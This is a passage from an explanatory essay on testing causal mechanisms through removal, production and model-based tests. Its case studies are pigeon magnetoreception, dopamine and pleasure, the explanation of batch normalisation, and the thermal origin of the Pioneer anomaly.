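Ruling out the cells did not weaken the evidence about the nerve. Reed warblers, for example, need an intact trigeminal nerve to correct their course after researchers move them 1,000 kilometres east. Nimpf and Keays call the six patches a myth but therefore leave open whether the nerve carries magnetic information. In other species the nerve also has branches to the nose and the inner ear, so researchers may have been looking at the wrong branch.

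Another candidate also failed a check of its identity. In 2016 newspapers reported the discovery of a magnetic protein, MagR, which supposedly joined a light-sensitive protein to form a microscopic compass needle. Nimpf and Keays point out that MagR is a new name for a protein that occurs in every vertebrate cell and helps handle iron. The proposed needle contains only 40 iron atoms. Even if their magnetism lined up perfectly, its energy in the Earth's field would be about 10⁻²⁵ joules, or 1/40,000 of the energy of random thermal motion. A bacterium's magnetite chain typically reaches about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, five times the thermal energy. Nimpf and Keays think the magnetic behaviour in the original experiments most likely came from contamination, a constant hazard in this field because laboratory glassware and blades shed magnetic particles.

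### The eye and the inner ear

The light-sensitive protein cryptochrome 4, which is found in the bird's retina, is a serious candidate for its magnetic sensor. When the protein absorbs light, an electron moves from one molecule to another, and the resulting pair switches between two states. A magnetic field can shift the balance between those states and so change the chemical products, which could give the bird a signal about the field's direction.

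Migrating birds find their direction in blue and green light but not in red, as expected if their compass needs a pigment that red light does not activate. Weak radio-frequency fields, which disturb the states of electrons, also disorient birds in most experiments. Flies and monarch butterflies need cryptochromes for their magnetic responses.

Cryptochrome 4 does not fit the role perfectly. Its light-absorbing part works at wavelengths of up to about 500 nanometres, yet birds can still orient in green light of 565 nanometres. Laboratory tests have shown that the protein responds to magnetic fields, but at 30 millitesla, about 600 times the strength of the Earth's field. Nimpf and Keays add that thermal energy is more than a million times as large as the effect of the Earth's field on the electrons. This is less of a problem here than it would be for a compass needle, which the field has to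 turn against thermal motion, because light supplies the energy for the reaction and the field only has to influence its course. It is not yet known whether the field can do so reliably enough in a living eye.

The inner ear was suggested even earlier, in 1882, when the French naturalist Camille Viguier speculated that the Earth's magnetic field produces small electric currents in the semicircular canals, the fluid-filled loops that register turns of the head. This would happen through electromagnetic induction, in which a conductor moving through a magnetic field develops a voltage. Modelling and experiments suggest that a pigeon's natural head movements could produce 7.9 to 9.6 billionths of a volt per centimetre in the canals, and sharks and rays can detect about 5 billionths of a volt per centimetre.

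Keays led the most thorough test of this idea, reported in *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain* (Nordmann, Balay and colleagues, 2025). The team exposed pigeons to magnetic stimuli in light and in darkness, then made the brains transparent and mapped which nerve cells had been active throughout the brain, instead of choosing a region in advance. Two areas responded in both light and darkness. One of them, the medial vestibular nucleus, receives signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. The team also measured gene activity in thousands of single cells from the semicircular canals and found hair cells with the molecules needed to detect very small voltages.

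These results show that magnetic stimuli affect the pigeon's brain in the dark, which a light-dependent sensor in the eye cannot explain. The evidence linking this effect to the hair cells is weaker. A cell that expresses the right genes is a possible voltage sensor, but those genes may simply tune it for hearing or balance. The vestibular nucleus also combines information from several senses, so its activity does not prove that the signal began in the ear. Nimpf and Keays had raised both caveats about earlier evidence for induction.

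### Macrophages again, in the liver

In May 2026, a German-led team proposed that pigeons sense magnetic fields with macrophages, the cell type whose discovery in the beak had discredited the supposed sensor there. In *Homing pigeon navigation relies on superparamagnetic macrophages under overcast conditions*, Lisowski and colleagues measured how tissue samples responded to a strong magnetic field. The liver responded most strongly, followed by the spleen. The team traced the liver's signal to macrophages loaded with ferritin. The iron particles in ferritin are superparamagnetic, meaning each is a tiny magnet whose direction flips at random at body temperature, although an outside field can partly align them.

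Simanaitis (2026), in *Pigeon Nav Part 2*, quotes the team's account of the main experiment. The researchers trained 34 pigeons to fly home along a 19-kilometre route. When complete cloud cover was forecast for the next day, they injected 18 randomly chosen birds with tiny fat droplets containing clodronate, a drug that kills macrophages. The other 16 received droplets without the drug. About a day later, the team released the birds one at a time with GPS trackers. All the control birds were home within 70 minutes. The treated birds scattered in random directions, and none came home that day while the cloud lasted. Once the sun was visible, they homed normally.

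If the drug had made no difference, the probability that random allocation would put exactly the 16 successful birds in the control group would be about one in two billion, so chance is not a serious explanation. The dispute is about why the drug had this effect.

The first objection is that ferritin contains the wrong kind of iron, which barely responds to a field as weak as the Earth's. In Scientific American's *A new study says homing pigeon livers act like compasses*, the geobiologist Joe Kirschvink says that attempts to model a superparamagnetic sensor had already reached a dead end. In Physics World's *Pigeons' immune system can sense Earth's magnetic field, study suggests*, the researchers answer that neighbouring particles reinforce one another's magnetism, and that the circles pigeons fly after release may help to imprint the field on them.

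Nobody has yet shown that this reinforcement is strong enough. In their largely favourable commentary *An iron compass in the liver*, Liu, Fang and Sankowski (2026) concede that a single cell's magnetism is negligible and ask for quantitative models. They also report that the liver showed the magnetic transition typical of such particles at about 12 kelvin (−261 °C). Above that temperature, and so in a pigeon's body at about 42 °C, the particles' magnetic directions fluctuate freely.

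A second objection is that clodronate may have affected the birds in some other way. The neuroscientist Pascal Malkemper wonders whether it agitated them. He is also surprised that the effect was so large, because pigeons also navigate by sight and smell and usually use the magnetic sense only as a last resort. The team chose foggy weather to hide landmarks, but fog does not remove smells.

The researchers mainly answer that treated birds homed normally in sunshine, so they could fly and wanted to get home. Kirschvink replies that pigeons' motivation differs on sunny days. Homing under cloud is probably also harder than homing in sunshine, so a slightly ill bird might manage only the sunny flight. The drug also kills macrophages throughout the body, so the experiment cannot single out the liver. The team examined another type of white blood cell that the drug can affect and found no iron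 in it. Those cells are therefore unlikely to be magnetic sensors, but losing them could still have harmed the birds.

The random allocation shows that the drug caused the birds to get lost, so Malkemper was too harsh in telling Scientific American that the study offers "a lot of correlational evidence and no causality". But only the drug and the weather varied between flights, so the results do not establish that the birds had lost a magnetic sense in particular. Disturbing the magnetic field around the birds would test this more directly. If treated pigeons have lost their magnetic sense, the disturbance should make untreated birds, but not treated ones, worse at homing under cloud.

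Finally, nobody has shown how a signal would get from the liver to the brain. In Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Pigeons navigate using magnetic sensors in their livers* (2026), Lisowski calls the findings the first concrete evidence of how the body perceives the magnetic field and passes that information to the brain. The evidence for the second part is anatomical. Some of the macrophages lie within about two thousandths of a millimetre of nerve fibres, but nobody has recorded a signal passing between them. Her senior colleague Christian Kurts was more cautious, telling Grandoni (*How do pigeons sense Earth's magnetic field?*, 2026) that there are "many gaps in the chain of arguments".

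### What the beak result rules out elsewhere

The liver proposal does not revive the beak sensor. It also does not contradict the 2012 finding that the beak cells were macrophages, because Lisowski's team agrees that the cells it found are macrophages. On its own, the 2012 identification shows that the beak cells were not sensors only if immune cells are never sensors, an assumption Lisowski's team rejects.

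Of the other observations from 2012, the wide variation in cell numbers counts against a fixed organ in the beak, but not against the liver hypothesis unless liver macrophages turn out to vary as much. The finding that the iron was in an ordinary storage form applies to both the beak and the liver, and it remains the most serious problem for the liver hypothesis. According to Liu and colleagues, Lisowski's team found none of these iron-loaded macrophages in the beak, where the Vienna team had counted up to 108,000 in one bird. Differences between birds or between the parts of the beak examined might explain the discrepancy.

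Magnetite also remains a candidate for the magnetic sensor, despite the failed claim about the beak. Curdt and colleagues cite studies that used other techniques to find magnetite-like crystals in the noses of rainbow trout, though Nimpf and Keays are still waiting for a clear, repeatable image of such crystals inside a sensory cell. The Vienna team refuted a claim about particular cells in the beak, and an iron-based sensor could still exist elsewhere.

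More than one of the remaining candidates could be right. In LMU's *An electric discovery* (2025), Keays suggests that a "dark compass" in the inner ear could exist alongside a light-dependent one in the eye, and that different animals may have evolved different sensors. In the ear study, Nordmann's team recorded brain responses to magnetic stimuli but did not disable the hair cells to see whether pigeons got lost. Lisowski's team did disable its candidate, in the liver, without showing that it responds to a field as weak as the Earth's.

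Liu and his co-authors say the liver claim still needs independent replication, among other things. *Data from* (Lisowski, Quetting and colleagues, 2026), a public archive, contains the GPS positions of all 34 birds, so other researchers can already check the analysis of the flights. But new experiments are needed to find out whether clodronate disorients pigeons for some reason unrelated to magnetism.

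## Intervening on the proposed cause

In a removal test of the chain X → M → Y, researchers keep the condition X, remove the component M and see whether the outcome Y still follows. Lisowski's team did this when it killed the macrophages in its pigeons. In a production test, researchers supply M without X and see whether Y appears. Researchers who study trained neural networks run both tests on individual activations.

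A component can fail one of these tests and still belong to the mechanism. A car won't start without its battery, for example, but the battery alone can't move the car. Researchers also have to rule out a less interesting explanation for each result.

| Result | Simplest conclusion | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| M removed, Y persists | Y does not need M | Some of M remained, or another part took over |
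| M removed, Y disappears | Y needs M | The removal damaged something else that Y needs |
| M supplied alone, Y appears | M is enough to produce Y | The method of supplying M also changed something else |
| M supplied alone, Y does not appear | M is not enough | The dose was too small, or M needs a partner |

When an effect Y persists after its proposed cause M is removed, the main problem is that a backup pathway may be producing it, as when one kidney makes up for the loss of the other. An experimenter can disable the backup as well, or measure Y before the backup has time to take over. If Y disappears, the main concern is that a side effect of the removal may be responsible. Experimenters usually guard against this by giving a control group the same procedure without the removal, repeating the test with a method that has different side effects, and putting M back to see whether Y returns.

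### Dopamine as the pleasure signal

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that nerve cells in the midbrain release in regions farther forward, including the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens. These cells become more active when an animal encounters food, sex or addictive drugs. In the early 1980s the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure these things give. His evidence was that animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors gradually stopped working for food, much as undrugged animals do when the food stops coming. Wise concluded that the food had lost its pleasure, and his proposal became known as the anhedonia hypothesis, after the term for an inability to feel pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that he and most of his colleagues believed it at the time.

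But an animal may stop working for food because it no longer enjoys the food, no longer cares about getting it, or has trouble moving. Kent Berridge and his colleagues therefore measured enjoyment without making the animal work for food. They ran a sugar solution through a tube into a rat's mouth and filmed its face. Rats respond to sweet tastes by sticking out their tongues and licking their paws, and to bitter tastes by gaping and shaking their heads. Human babies make similar faces on the day they are born.

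The test assumes that these reactions reflect pleasure. Nobody can check what a rat feels, but the reactions do respond to other changes in the brain. Morphine in part of the nucleus accumbens increases the positive ones, while damage to the ventral pallidum makes rats react to sugar as if it were bitter. If dopamine produced pleasure, removing it should have visibly changed the reactions too.

### Rats without dopamine

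*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) reported the first experiment of this kind. A toxin that destroys dopamine neurons left rats unwilling to eat or drink but hardly changed their reactions to tastes. However, the toxin had removed only about 85 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, and the team had not measured the nucleus accumbens, where more had probably survived. The remaining dopamine might have been enough to produce pleasure.

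Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tried to close this gap. They injected the toxin at a point where the nerve fibres to both regions run close together. Of the 28 rats they treated, 12 refused all food throughout the main tests, and the researchers kept them alive by stomach tube. Control rats had the same operation without the toxin. Afterwards the team measured how much dopamine each rat had lost:

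| Rats | Loss in the neostriatum | Loss in the nucleus accumbens |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 90% | 74% |
| The 8 with the greatest neostriatal loss | 98.8% | 85% |
| The 3 with the greatest loss in both regions | Over 99% | 99% |

The treated rats reacted to sugar as positively as the control rats did, and both groups reacted more to a stronger solution. The eight rats with the greatest neostriatal loss showed more positive reactions than the controls, averaging 5.9 against 3.3. With standard errors of 0.9 and 0.8, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.2. If the toxin had halved the rats' enjoyment, they should have averaged about 1.65 fewer reactions than the controls. They averaged 2.6 more, which is about 3.5 standard errors above that prediction. This is much stronger evidence than the lack of a significant difference between the groups would be on its own.

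The reactions could have been brainstem reflexes that persist while the rest of the brain feels nothing. Rats whose brainstem has been cut off from the forebrain still react to sweet and bitter tastes, but they cannot learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and Robinson therefore gave their rats a new sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. The rats without dopamine learned to react with disgust, as the controls did. In a third experiment, the sedative diazepam increased positive reactions to sugar in both groups, as it does in normal rats.

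The weakest point is that only three rats had lost nearly all the dopamine in both regions. One of them still reacted positively to the drink that had made it ill, although it also showed more disgust. Diazepam roughly tripled these three rats' positive reactions, but with so few animals the increase was not statistically significant. The larger group of eight still had about 15 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

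Receptor-blocking drugs are a useful second test because they act quickly and leave the brain little time to adapt. They also left taste reactions intact. Linda Parker and her colleagues had earlier found signs that one such drug gradually made sweet tastes less pleasant, but Berridge and Robinson report that the crucial finding did not replicate when laboratories re-examined it together.

Yet another measure, the length of licking bursts, gives a different answer. Rats that drink freely lick in bursts, which get shorter when the sugar solution is diluted. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that drugs blocking one family of dopamine receptors also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that a rat has to approach the spout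 and choose to drink, so its licking also depends on motivation. This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any behaviour that suggests a loss of pleasure. Human studies are valuable here because people can say separately how much they like something and how much they want more.

### Raising dopamine instead

Most studies of people with reduced or blocked dopamine are consistent with the rat experiments. Berridge cites several in which lowering or blocking dopamine reduced how much people wanted food or cocaine, but not how much they said they liked it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings.

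Production tests also went against the pleasure account. Berridge and a colleague stimulated rats' brains with an electrode that activates dopamine neurons. The rats ate eagerly, but their reactions to the taste of food became no more positive and, if anything, slightly more negative. The electrode also excites other kinds of cells, so this result alone would not be conclusive. But mice bred to have permanently high dopamine also pursue sweet food more eagerly without showing more positive reactions to it. Injecting opioids into certain tiny brain regions does double or triple positive reactions to taste, so the measure can detect an increase in pleasure.

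Berridge reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, does not raise people's ratings of pleasure. Music may be an exception, since Laura Ferreri and her colleagues found in 2019 that L-DOPA increased people's enjoyment of music and that a dopamine-blocking drug reduced it. Dopamine may matter more for music than for sweet tastes because listeners constantly anticipate what comes next. The music finding makes it risky to generalise from sweet tastes to every pleasure.

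In 1997 Wise himself told *Science* that he no longer believed the amount of pleasure was proportional to the amount of dopamine in the brain, though he still thought dopamine was important for reward. *Dopamine and Reward* (Wise, 2008) treats the anhedonia hypothesis as one of several related hypotheses. Another is that dopamine reinforces behaviour, which it could do without producing pleasure.

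### Wanting without liking

Berridge and Robinson's replacement is incentive salience, the idea that dopamine makes a reward, or a cue that predicts it, attractive and worth pursuing. They call this "wanting", as opposed to "liking". It explains how a rat could starve next to food it would enjoy if someone put it in its mouth. It also offers an explanation of addiction: repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so that people crave a drug more while enjoying it the same or less.

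The removal experiments are better evidence against the pleasure account than for the "wanting" account that succeeded it. *Putting desire on a budget* describes work by John Salamone and others in which changing dopamine altered how hard animals would work for the better of two foods, but not which food they preferred when both were easy to get. This suggests that dopamine affects willingness to make an effort, which overlaps with "wanting" but is not identical to it.

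Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, say that researchers who study emotion have mostly abandoned the pleasure account. They also quote prominent addiction researchers who, as late as 2016, linked weaker dopamine signalling to reduced pleasure. *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context*, a 2023 review, still gives dopamine a critical role in subjective pleasure. Psychiatrists still use "anhedonia" for both loss of interest and loss of pleasure, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, a 2026 expert report, calls for new terminology that separates them. The report links dopamine mainly to anticipation, motivation and learning.

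### Batch normalisation

In a similar case from machine learning, everyone agreed that a technique worked and most people accepted its inventors' explanation. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a step that makes neural networks train faster. With it, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps.

A network usually trains on a small batch of examples at a time. For each unit, batch normalisation takes the unit's values across the batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

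x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training, so it can give the values a different spread and average if that works better. If a unit produces the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples, the mean and variance are both 5, and the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. In their account, each layer of a network learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which are also learning, so the distribution of its inputs keeps changing and it has to keep readjusting. Batch normalisation fixes the mean and variance of those inputs, which was supposed to reduce the shift. In the chain, X is the normalisation step, M is the reduced shift and Y is the faster training.

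### Adding the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by keeping batch normalisation but making the layer inputs unstable. They trained a standard image network on small pictures with and without batch normalisation. In a third version, they normalised the values and then added random noise whose mean and variance changed at every training step. This made the inputs to the next layer less stable than in the network without normalisation.

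The noisy network trained almost as fast as the normalised one and much faster than the ordinary one. If batch normalisation worked by keeping the inputs stable, the noise should have destroyed most of the benefit.

The same amount of noise prevented the ordinary network from training at all, so unstable inputs can hurt a network, and batch normalisation somehow protects against them. A defender of the original explanation could add that random noise differs from the gradual change Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind. A layer might learn to ignore noise that averages out, yet still have trouble adjusting to a steady drift. The next normalisation step would also correct part of the disturbance. These replies leave room for some version of the explanation, but the simple version, in which training is fast because the inputs have a stable mean and variance, fits the results poorly.

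### Measuring the shift through gradients

Santurkar and colleagues then tried a broader definition of the shift. Networks learn by following gradients, which indicate how the error, or loss, would change if each weight changed slightly. A layer's gradient is calculated on the assumption that the earlier layers stay as they are, but in fact all layers change at once. The team therefore calculated each layer's gradient twice, before and after updating the earlier layers, and defined the shift as the size of the difference:

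shift = ‖G − G′‖

For example, suppose a network with two weights has output w₁ × w₂ × x and its loss is half the squared error. The input x and the target are both 1, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2. The output is 2, so the error is 1. The gradient for w₁ is the error times w₂, which is 2, and the gradient for w₂ is the error times w₁, which is 1. A step on w₁ with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers it to 0.8. With w₂ still at 2, the output is now 1.6 and the gradient for w₂ is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The shift is therefore 0.52, about half of the original gradient for w₂.

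If the original explanation were right in this broader sense, normalisation should make the two gradients more alike. In the image network, the shift was about as large with normalisation as without it, or larger. The difference was greatest in a 25-layer network without the usual non-linear functions. This network had almost no shift without normalisation. With normalisation, the two gradients were nearly unrelated, yet the network trained much better.

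Finally, the team replaced batch normalisation with related steps that also subtract the mean but divide by other measures of size. The distribution of the inputs then shifted more than in networks without normalisation, but training improved about as much as with batch normalisation. In the 25-layer network, one alternative did better. Together with the noise experiment, this is strong evidence that the benefit does not depend on stable inputs.

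### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalisation helps by making the loss surface smoother. This surface gives the loss for every setting of the network's weights, and training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss. When the surface is rugged, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slope a few steps away, so only small steps are safe. Smoothing it allows larger steps, so the network can learn faster.

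To measure this, the team moved along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient was nearly a hundred times more stable in the normalised network.

They also proved a limit on how steep the loss can be with respect to a unit's values. If g is the gradient without normalisation, ĝ the gradient with it, and m the number of examples in the batch, then:

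‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²]

If the four values from before have gradients of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the squared length of g is 12. The gradients add up to 4, so the first subtraction is 16/4 = 4. Multiplying each gradient by its normalised value and adding the results gives about −5.37, so the second subtraction is 28.8/4 = 7.2. If γ equals σ, the squared length of the gradient with normalisation is at most 12 − 4 − 7.2 = 0.8. The reduction is unusually large in this example. The first subtraction removes the part of the gradient that would move all four values up or down together, and the second removes the part that would spread them out or squeeze them. Normalisation undoes both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss.

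The proof treats γ and β as constants, and if γ is larger than σ, the factor in front can make the surface steeper. The corresponding result for the weights, which are what training changes, covers only the worst case.

The experiments show that normalised networks have smoother loss surfaces and train faster, but not that the smoothness causes the speed. Santurkar and colleagues tested the old mechanism by removing the stability of the inputs. They did not run the equivalent test of their own mechanism, which would have been to make the loss surface rough again while keeping the normalisation.

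### Later work on batch normalisation

In *Revisiting Internal Covariate Shift for Batch Normalization* (2021), Muhammad Awais and two colleagues designed a normalisation step that, by their account, had the properties cited in the newer explanations, including a smoother loss surface, but did not reduce internal covariate shift. It performed poorly, and they concluded that reducing the shift matters after all. Their result challenges the idea that smoothness is sufficient, but it does not explain why Santurkar's noisy networks trained so well.

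The effect of normalisation depends on the design of the network. In 2019 Greg Yang and colleagues showed that in simple, very deep networks, batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth at the start of training. Such networks cannot be trained beyond a certain depth, so normalisation does not always make the loss landscape easier to optimise.

Most deep image networks avoid this problem with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Santurkar and colleagues had left such networks out because the shortcuts bring some of the same benefits as normalisation. In 2020 Soham De and Samuel Smith found that batch normalisation makes each block contribute little at first, so the network behaves like a much shallower one. They then ran what amounts to a production test by shrinking the blocks' contributions directly, without normalisation. This made very deep networks trainable,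 although normalisation still had other advantages, such as allowing higher learning rates with large batches.

In 2021 De, Smith and others built image classifiers without batch normalisation that matched or beat the best normalised ones. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a related step called layer normalisation. In 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a simple S-shaped function that calculates no means or variances, and the networks trained about as well. These results show that normalisation is dispensable if other parts of the design compensate, but not how it helps when it is used. It may well help in several ways at once. Ioffe and Szegedy had themselves noted that it improves the flow of gradients and permits higher learning rates.

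### Can a vague mechanism be refuted?

Ioffe and Szegedy defined internal covariate shift as the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by changes in its parameters. They did not say how to measure this change, which could be in the mean and variance, the whole shape of the distribution, or the relations between units. Santurkar and colleagues therefore had to choose their own definitions, and anyone who wants to defend the explanation can say that they chose the wrong ones.

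In a much-discussed 2017 talk to machine-learning researchers, Ali Rahimi asked what internal covariate shift was and where the evidence was that batch normalisation reduced it. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made the same complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They pointed out that the original paper never specified how to measure the shift, yet other authors had repeated its explanation as established fact.

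A vague explanation is hard to refute, but it is also hard to support. Without a way to measure the shift, nobody can show that it fell when training got faster. A reasonable way to proceed is to write down the most natural precise versions of the explanation and test each one, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Defenders who reject those versions then have to supply another, as Awais and colleagues tried to do.

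Textbooks treat the explanation differently. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow and others, presents batch normalisation as a response to the difficulty of updating many layers at once, which is close to the problem the gradient measure later captured. *Dive into Deep Learning*, which Lipton co-wrote, describes internal covariate shift as an underspecified intuition with a misleading name. Research papers still often introduce batch normalisation as a way to reduce internal covariate shift. Even authors who doubt the explanation repeat it when they cite the original paper in full, because its subtitle is *Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*.

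## Making a mechanism predict numbers

Ioffe and Szegedy explained batch normalisation in terms of internal covariate shift but never supplied a measure of it, so critics had to invent their own. People who write a mechanism as equations or as a simulation, by contrast, have to state what each quantity is and how strongly it affects the others. Anyone can then run a model-based test by comparing the resulting numbers with data.

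Researchers usually start by writing the mechanism as equations and setting the constants in them, called parameters, preferably from measurements unrelated to the disputed effect. They then calculate what the mechanism predicts and how uncertain the prediction is. Finally, they check whether the mechanism fits the data better than a rival mechanism or a null model does. A null model describes what the data would look like if the claimed mechanism were absent. Researchers who study neural networks, for instance, use networks with random weights as null models. A faulty null model can mislead researchers for decades, as it did in the dispute over basketball players' "hot hand".

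The test is much weaker if the parameters are free. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the hormone explained only a quarter of the drop. If nobody had measured the hormone's effect separately, a defender could have assumed it was four times as strong and explained the whole drop.

### Two spacecraft and a missing force

NASA launched Pioneer 10 in 1972 and Pioneer 11 in 1973. After passing the giant planets, they coasted out of the solar system in roughly opposite directions. Engineers tracked them by the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when its source moves. The frequency slowly drifted from the predicted value, and the drift corresponded to an extra acceleration towards the Sun of (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. In ten years, that changes a spacecraft's speed by about 28 centimetres per second. The discrepancy was first noticed in 1980, but NASA waited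 until 1998 to publish it, as ten Boom (2013) recounts in *The Pioneer Anomaly*.

Some physicists suspected that the law of gravity was wrong. *Tests of general relativity in the solar system* (2008) calls the failure to confirm the known laws of gravity the experiment's most notable output. *The Pioneer Anomaly in the Light of New Data* (2009) adds that Newton's laws would remain unconfirmed in the outer solar system until someone found a natural cause. Theorists proposed dark matter and modified laws of gravity. But planets, moons and large comets show no such acceleration, so a new force would have to act on spacecraft and not on heavy bodies, whereas gravity normally accelerates all masses alike.

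The ordinary rival was heat. Infrared radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that radiates more heat to one side gets a tiny push towards the other. The push equals the excess power divided by the speed of light. Modenini and Tortora (2013), in *Pioneer 10 and 11 orbit determination analysis shows no discrepancy*, put the mass of each spacecraft at about 250 kilograms. A beam strong enough to produce the whole anomaly would then need a power of

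250 × 8.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 66 watts

The plutonium generators on each Pioneer gave off nearly 2,580 watts at launch, so an imbalance of 2.5 per cent would have been enough.

The physicist J. I. Katz made this suggestion in 1999, but the team that had reported the anomaly rejected it. One objection was that the heat should fade as the plutonium decays, while the acceleration seemed constant. Later estimates made heat look more promising. One that *The Pioneer Anomaly* (2010), a review, cites gave about 45 watts of directed heat, enough to account for 67 per cent of the anomaly.

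### The thermal force at one distance

Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, wrote the thermal explanation as one equation:

a = (η₁W₁ + η₂W₂) / (mc)

Here W₁ is the waste heat of the generators, W₂ is the heat from electrical equipment inside the spacecraft, m is the mass and c is the speed of light. The efficiencies η₁ and η₂ measure how effectively each kind of heat pushes the spacecraft. An efficiency is 1 if all the heat leaves in a single beam pointing away from the Sun, and 0 if it leaves equally in all directions. The generators sit on long booms and radiate almost evenly, although the back of the dish antenna reflects some of their heat. The equipment sits behind the antenna, and much of its heat escapes through louvres on the side facing away from the Sun.

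To find the efficiencies, the team built a thermal model of the spacecraft from about 3,300 surface elements. They entered the corners of each surface by hand because nobody had computer drawings of a craft designed forty years earlier, and *Pioneer Anomaly* (2007) reports that only a few detailed paper drawings had turned up. For each of eleven distances from the Sun, they used the power readings the spacecraft had sent home to calculate the temperature of every surface, then recorded how much radiation reached each part of an imaginary black sphere around the craft.

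The team adjusted uncertain properties, such as how well the insulation held heat, to match readings from the craft's temperature sensors, not the anomalous acceleration. The finished model reproduced the temperatures at the base of the generators' cooling fins to within 2 degrees. It gave η₁ = 0.0104 and η₂ = 0.406.

With these values, the force at any distance takes only a few lines to calculate. Pioneer 10 was 40 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is around the start of 1987, 14.5 years after July 1972, when its generators produced 2,578 watts of heat. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 87.74 years, so they were then producing:

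2,578 × 2^(−14.5/87.74) ≈ 2,299 watts

Of this, 94 watts became electricity, which leaves 2,205 watts for W₁. The power readings for this distance show that equipment inside the craft turned 76.9 watts into heat, which is W₂. The rest of the electricity went to external components and the radio beam.

| Source | Heat | Efficiency | Directed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 2,205 W | 0.0104 | 22.9 W |
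| Equipment inside the craft | 76.9 W | 0.406 | 31.2 W |
| Total | | | 54.1 W |

Dividing 54.1 watts by 250 kilograms and the speed of light gives an acceleration of about 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, or 83 per cent of the published anomaly.

### A second estimate from the radio signal

Turyshev and his co-authors also estimated the efficiencies without the thermal model. They calculated Pioneer 10's path with many pairs of values and found that 0.0144 and 0.480 agreed best with the Doppler record. At the distance in the example, these values give a directed power of about 69 watts. The thermal model's 54 watts are about 80 per cent of that, the same as the overall match the team reported.

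The radio data determine the total force well but constrain its source only weakly. With η₁ set to zero and η₂ to 0.886, the remaining mismatch was 4.52 millihertz, hardly more than the minimum of 4.45. Those values imply 68 watts, almost the same total as the best fit. Values of 0.0120 and 0.369, which imply about 55 watts, raised the mismatch to 7.11 millihertz. The thermal model's central estimate is therefore too small to fit the tracking data well, and the explanation depends on how large the error in that estimate could be.

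The team estimated a possible error of 26.3 per cent of the anomaly, almost all of it from the paint on the generators. Years of sunlight may have changed how well the Sun-facing surfaces radiate. If they radiated slightly less, more heat would leave on the far side and the push towards the Sun would grow. The team assigned this an error of 25 per cent and all other sources together 8.1 per cent, which combine as √(25² + 8.1²) = 26.3. The regions of plausible values for η₁ and η₂ from the two methods overlapped, and the team concluded that no statistically significant anomaly remained.

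The paint is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody had published measurements of how this coating ages in sunlight. Similar paints have gained or lost up to 5 per cent of their ability to radiate heat, so ageing could have widened the gap as easily as closed it. But the missing 15 watts are less than 1 per cent of the generators' heat, so a small change in the paint would be enough to account for them. The team suggested testing this with a hot replica of a generator in a vacuum chamber.

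If heat causes the acceleration, the acceleration should also fade. The tracking data fit an acceleration that halves every 28.8 ± 2.0 years, which agrees reasonably well with the thermal model's prediction of 36.9 ± 6.7 years. The acceleration fades faster than the plutonium decays because the ageing generators turned less and less of their heat into electricity, and heat from the equipment they powered produces more than half of the acceleration. But ten Boom points out that in an earlier analysis by Turyshev's group, a fading acceleration fitted the tracking data only marginally better than a constant one. The size of the acceleration is therefore better evidence for heat than its decline is.

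### Other calculations and dissent

Two other groups built their own thermal models. Rievers and Lämmerzahl (2011), in *High precision thermal modeling of complex systems*, concluded that heat probably explains Pioneer 10's acceleration. They applied the same method to an unexplained change in the motion of the Rosetta spacecraft as it flew past Earth, and found that heat was not the cause. The Rosetta result makes their Pioneer conclusion more convincing because it shows that the method can rule heat out.

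Turyshev and colleagues had analysed Pioneer 10 in detail but had made only spot checks on Pioneer 11, which showed nothing surprising. Modenini and Tortora included a thermal force in the calculated paths of both spacecraft and needed no further acceleration to fit the tracking data. Their model also helps to explain why the force once looked constant. Sunlight warmed the front of the antenna, which radiated towards the Sun and partly cancelled the push from behind. This opposing force shrank as the spacecraft moved away from the Sun, so the total did not fall in proportion to the power on board.

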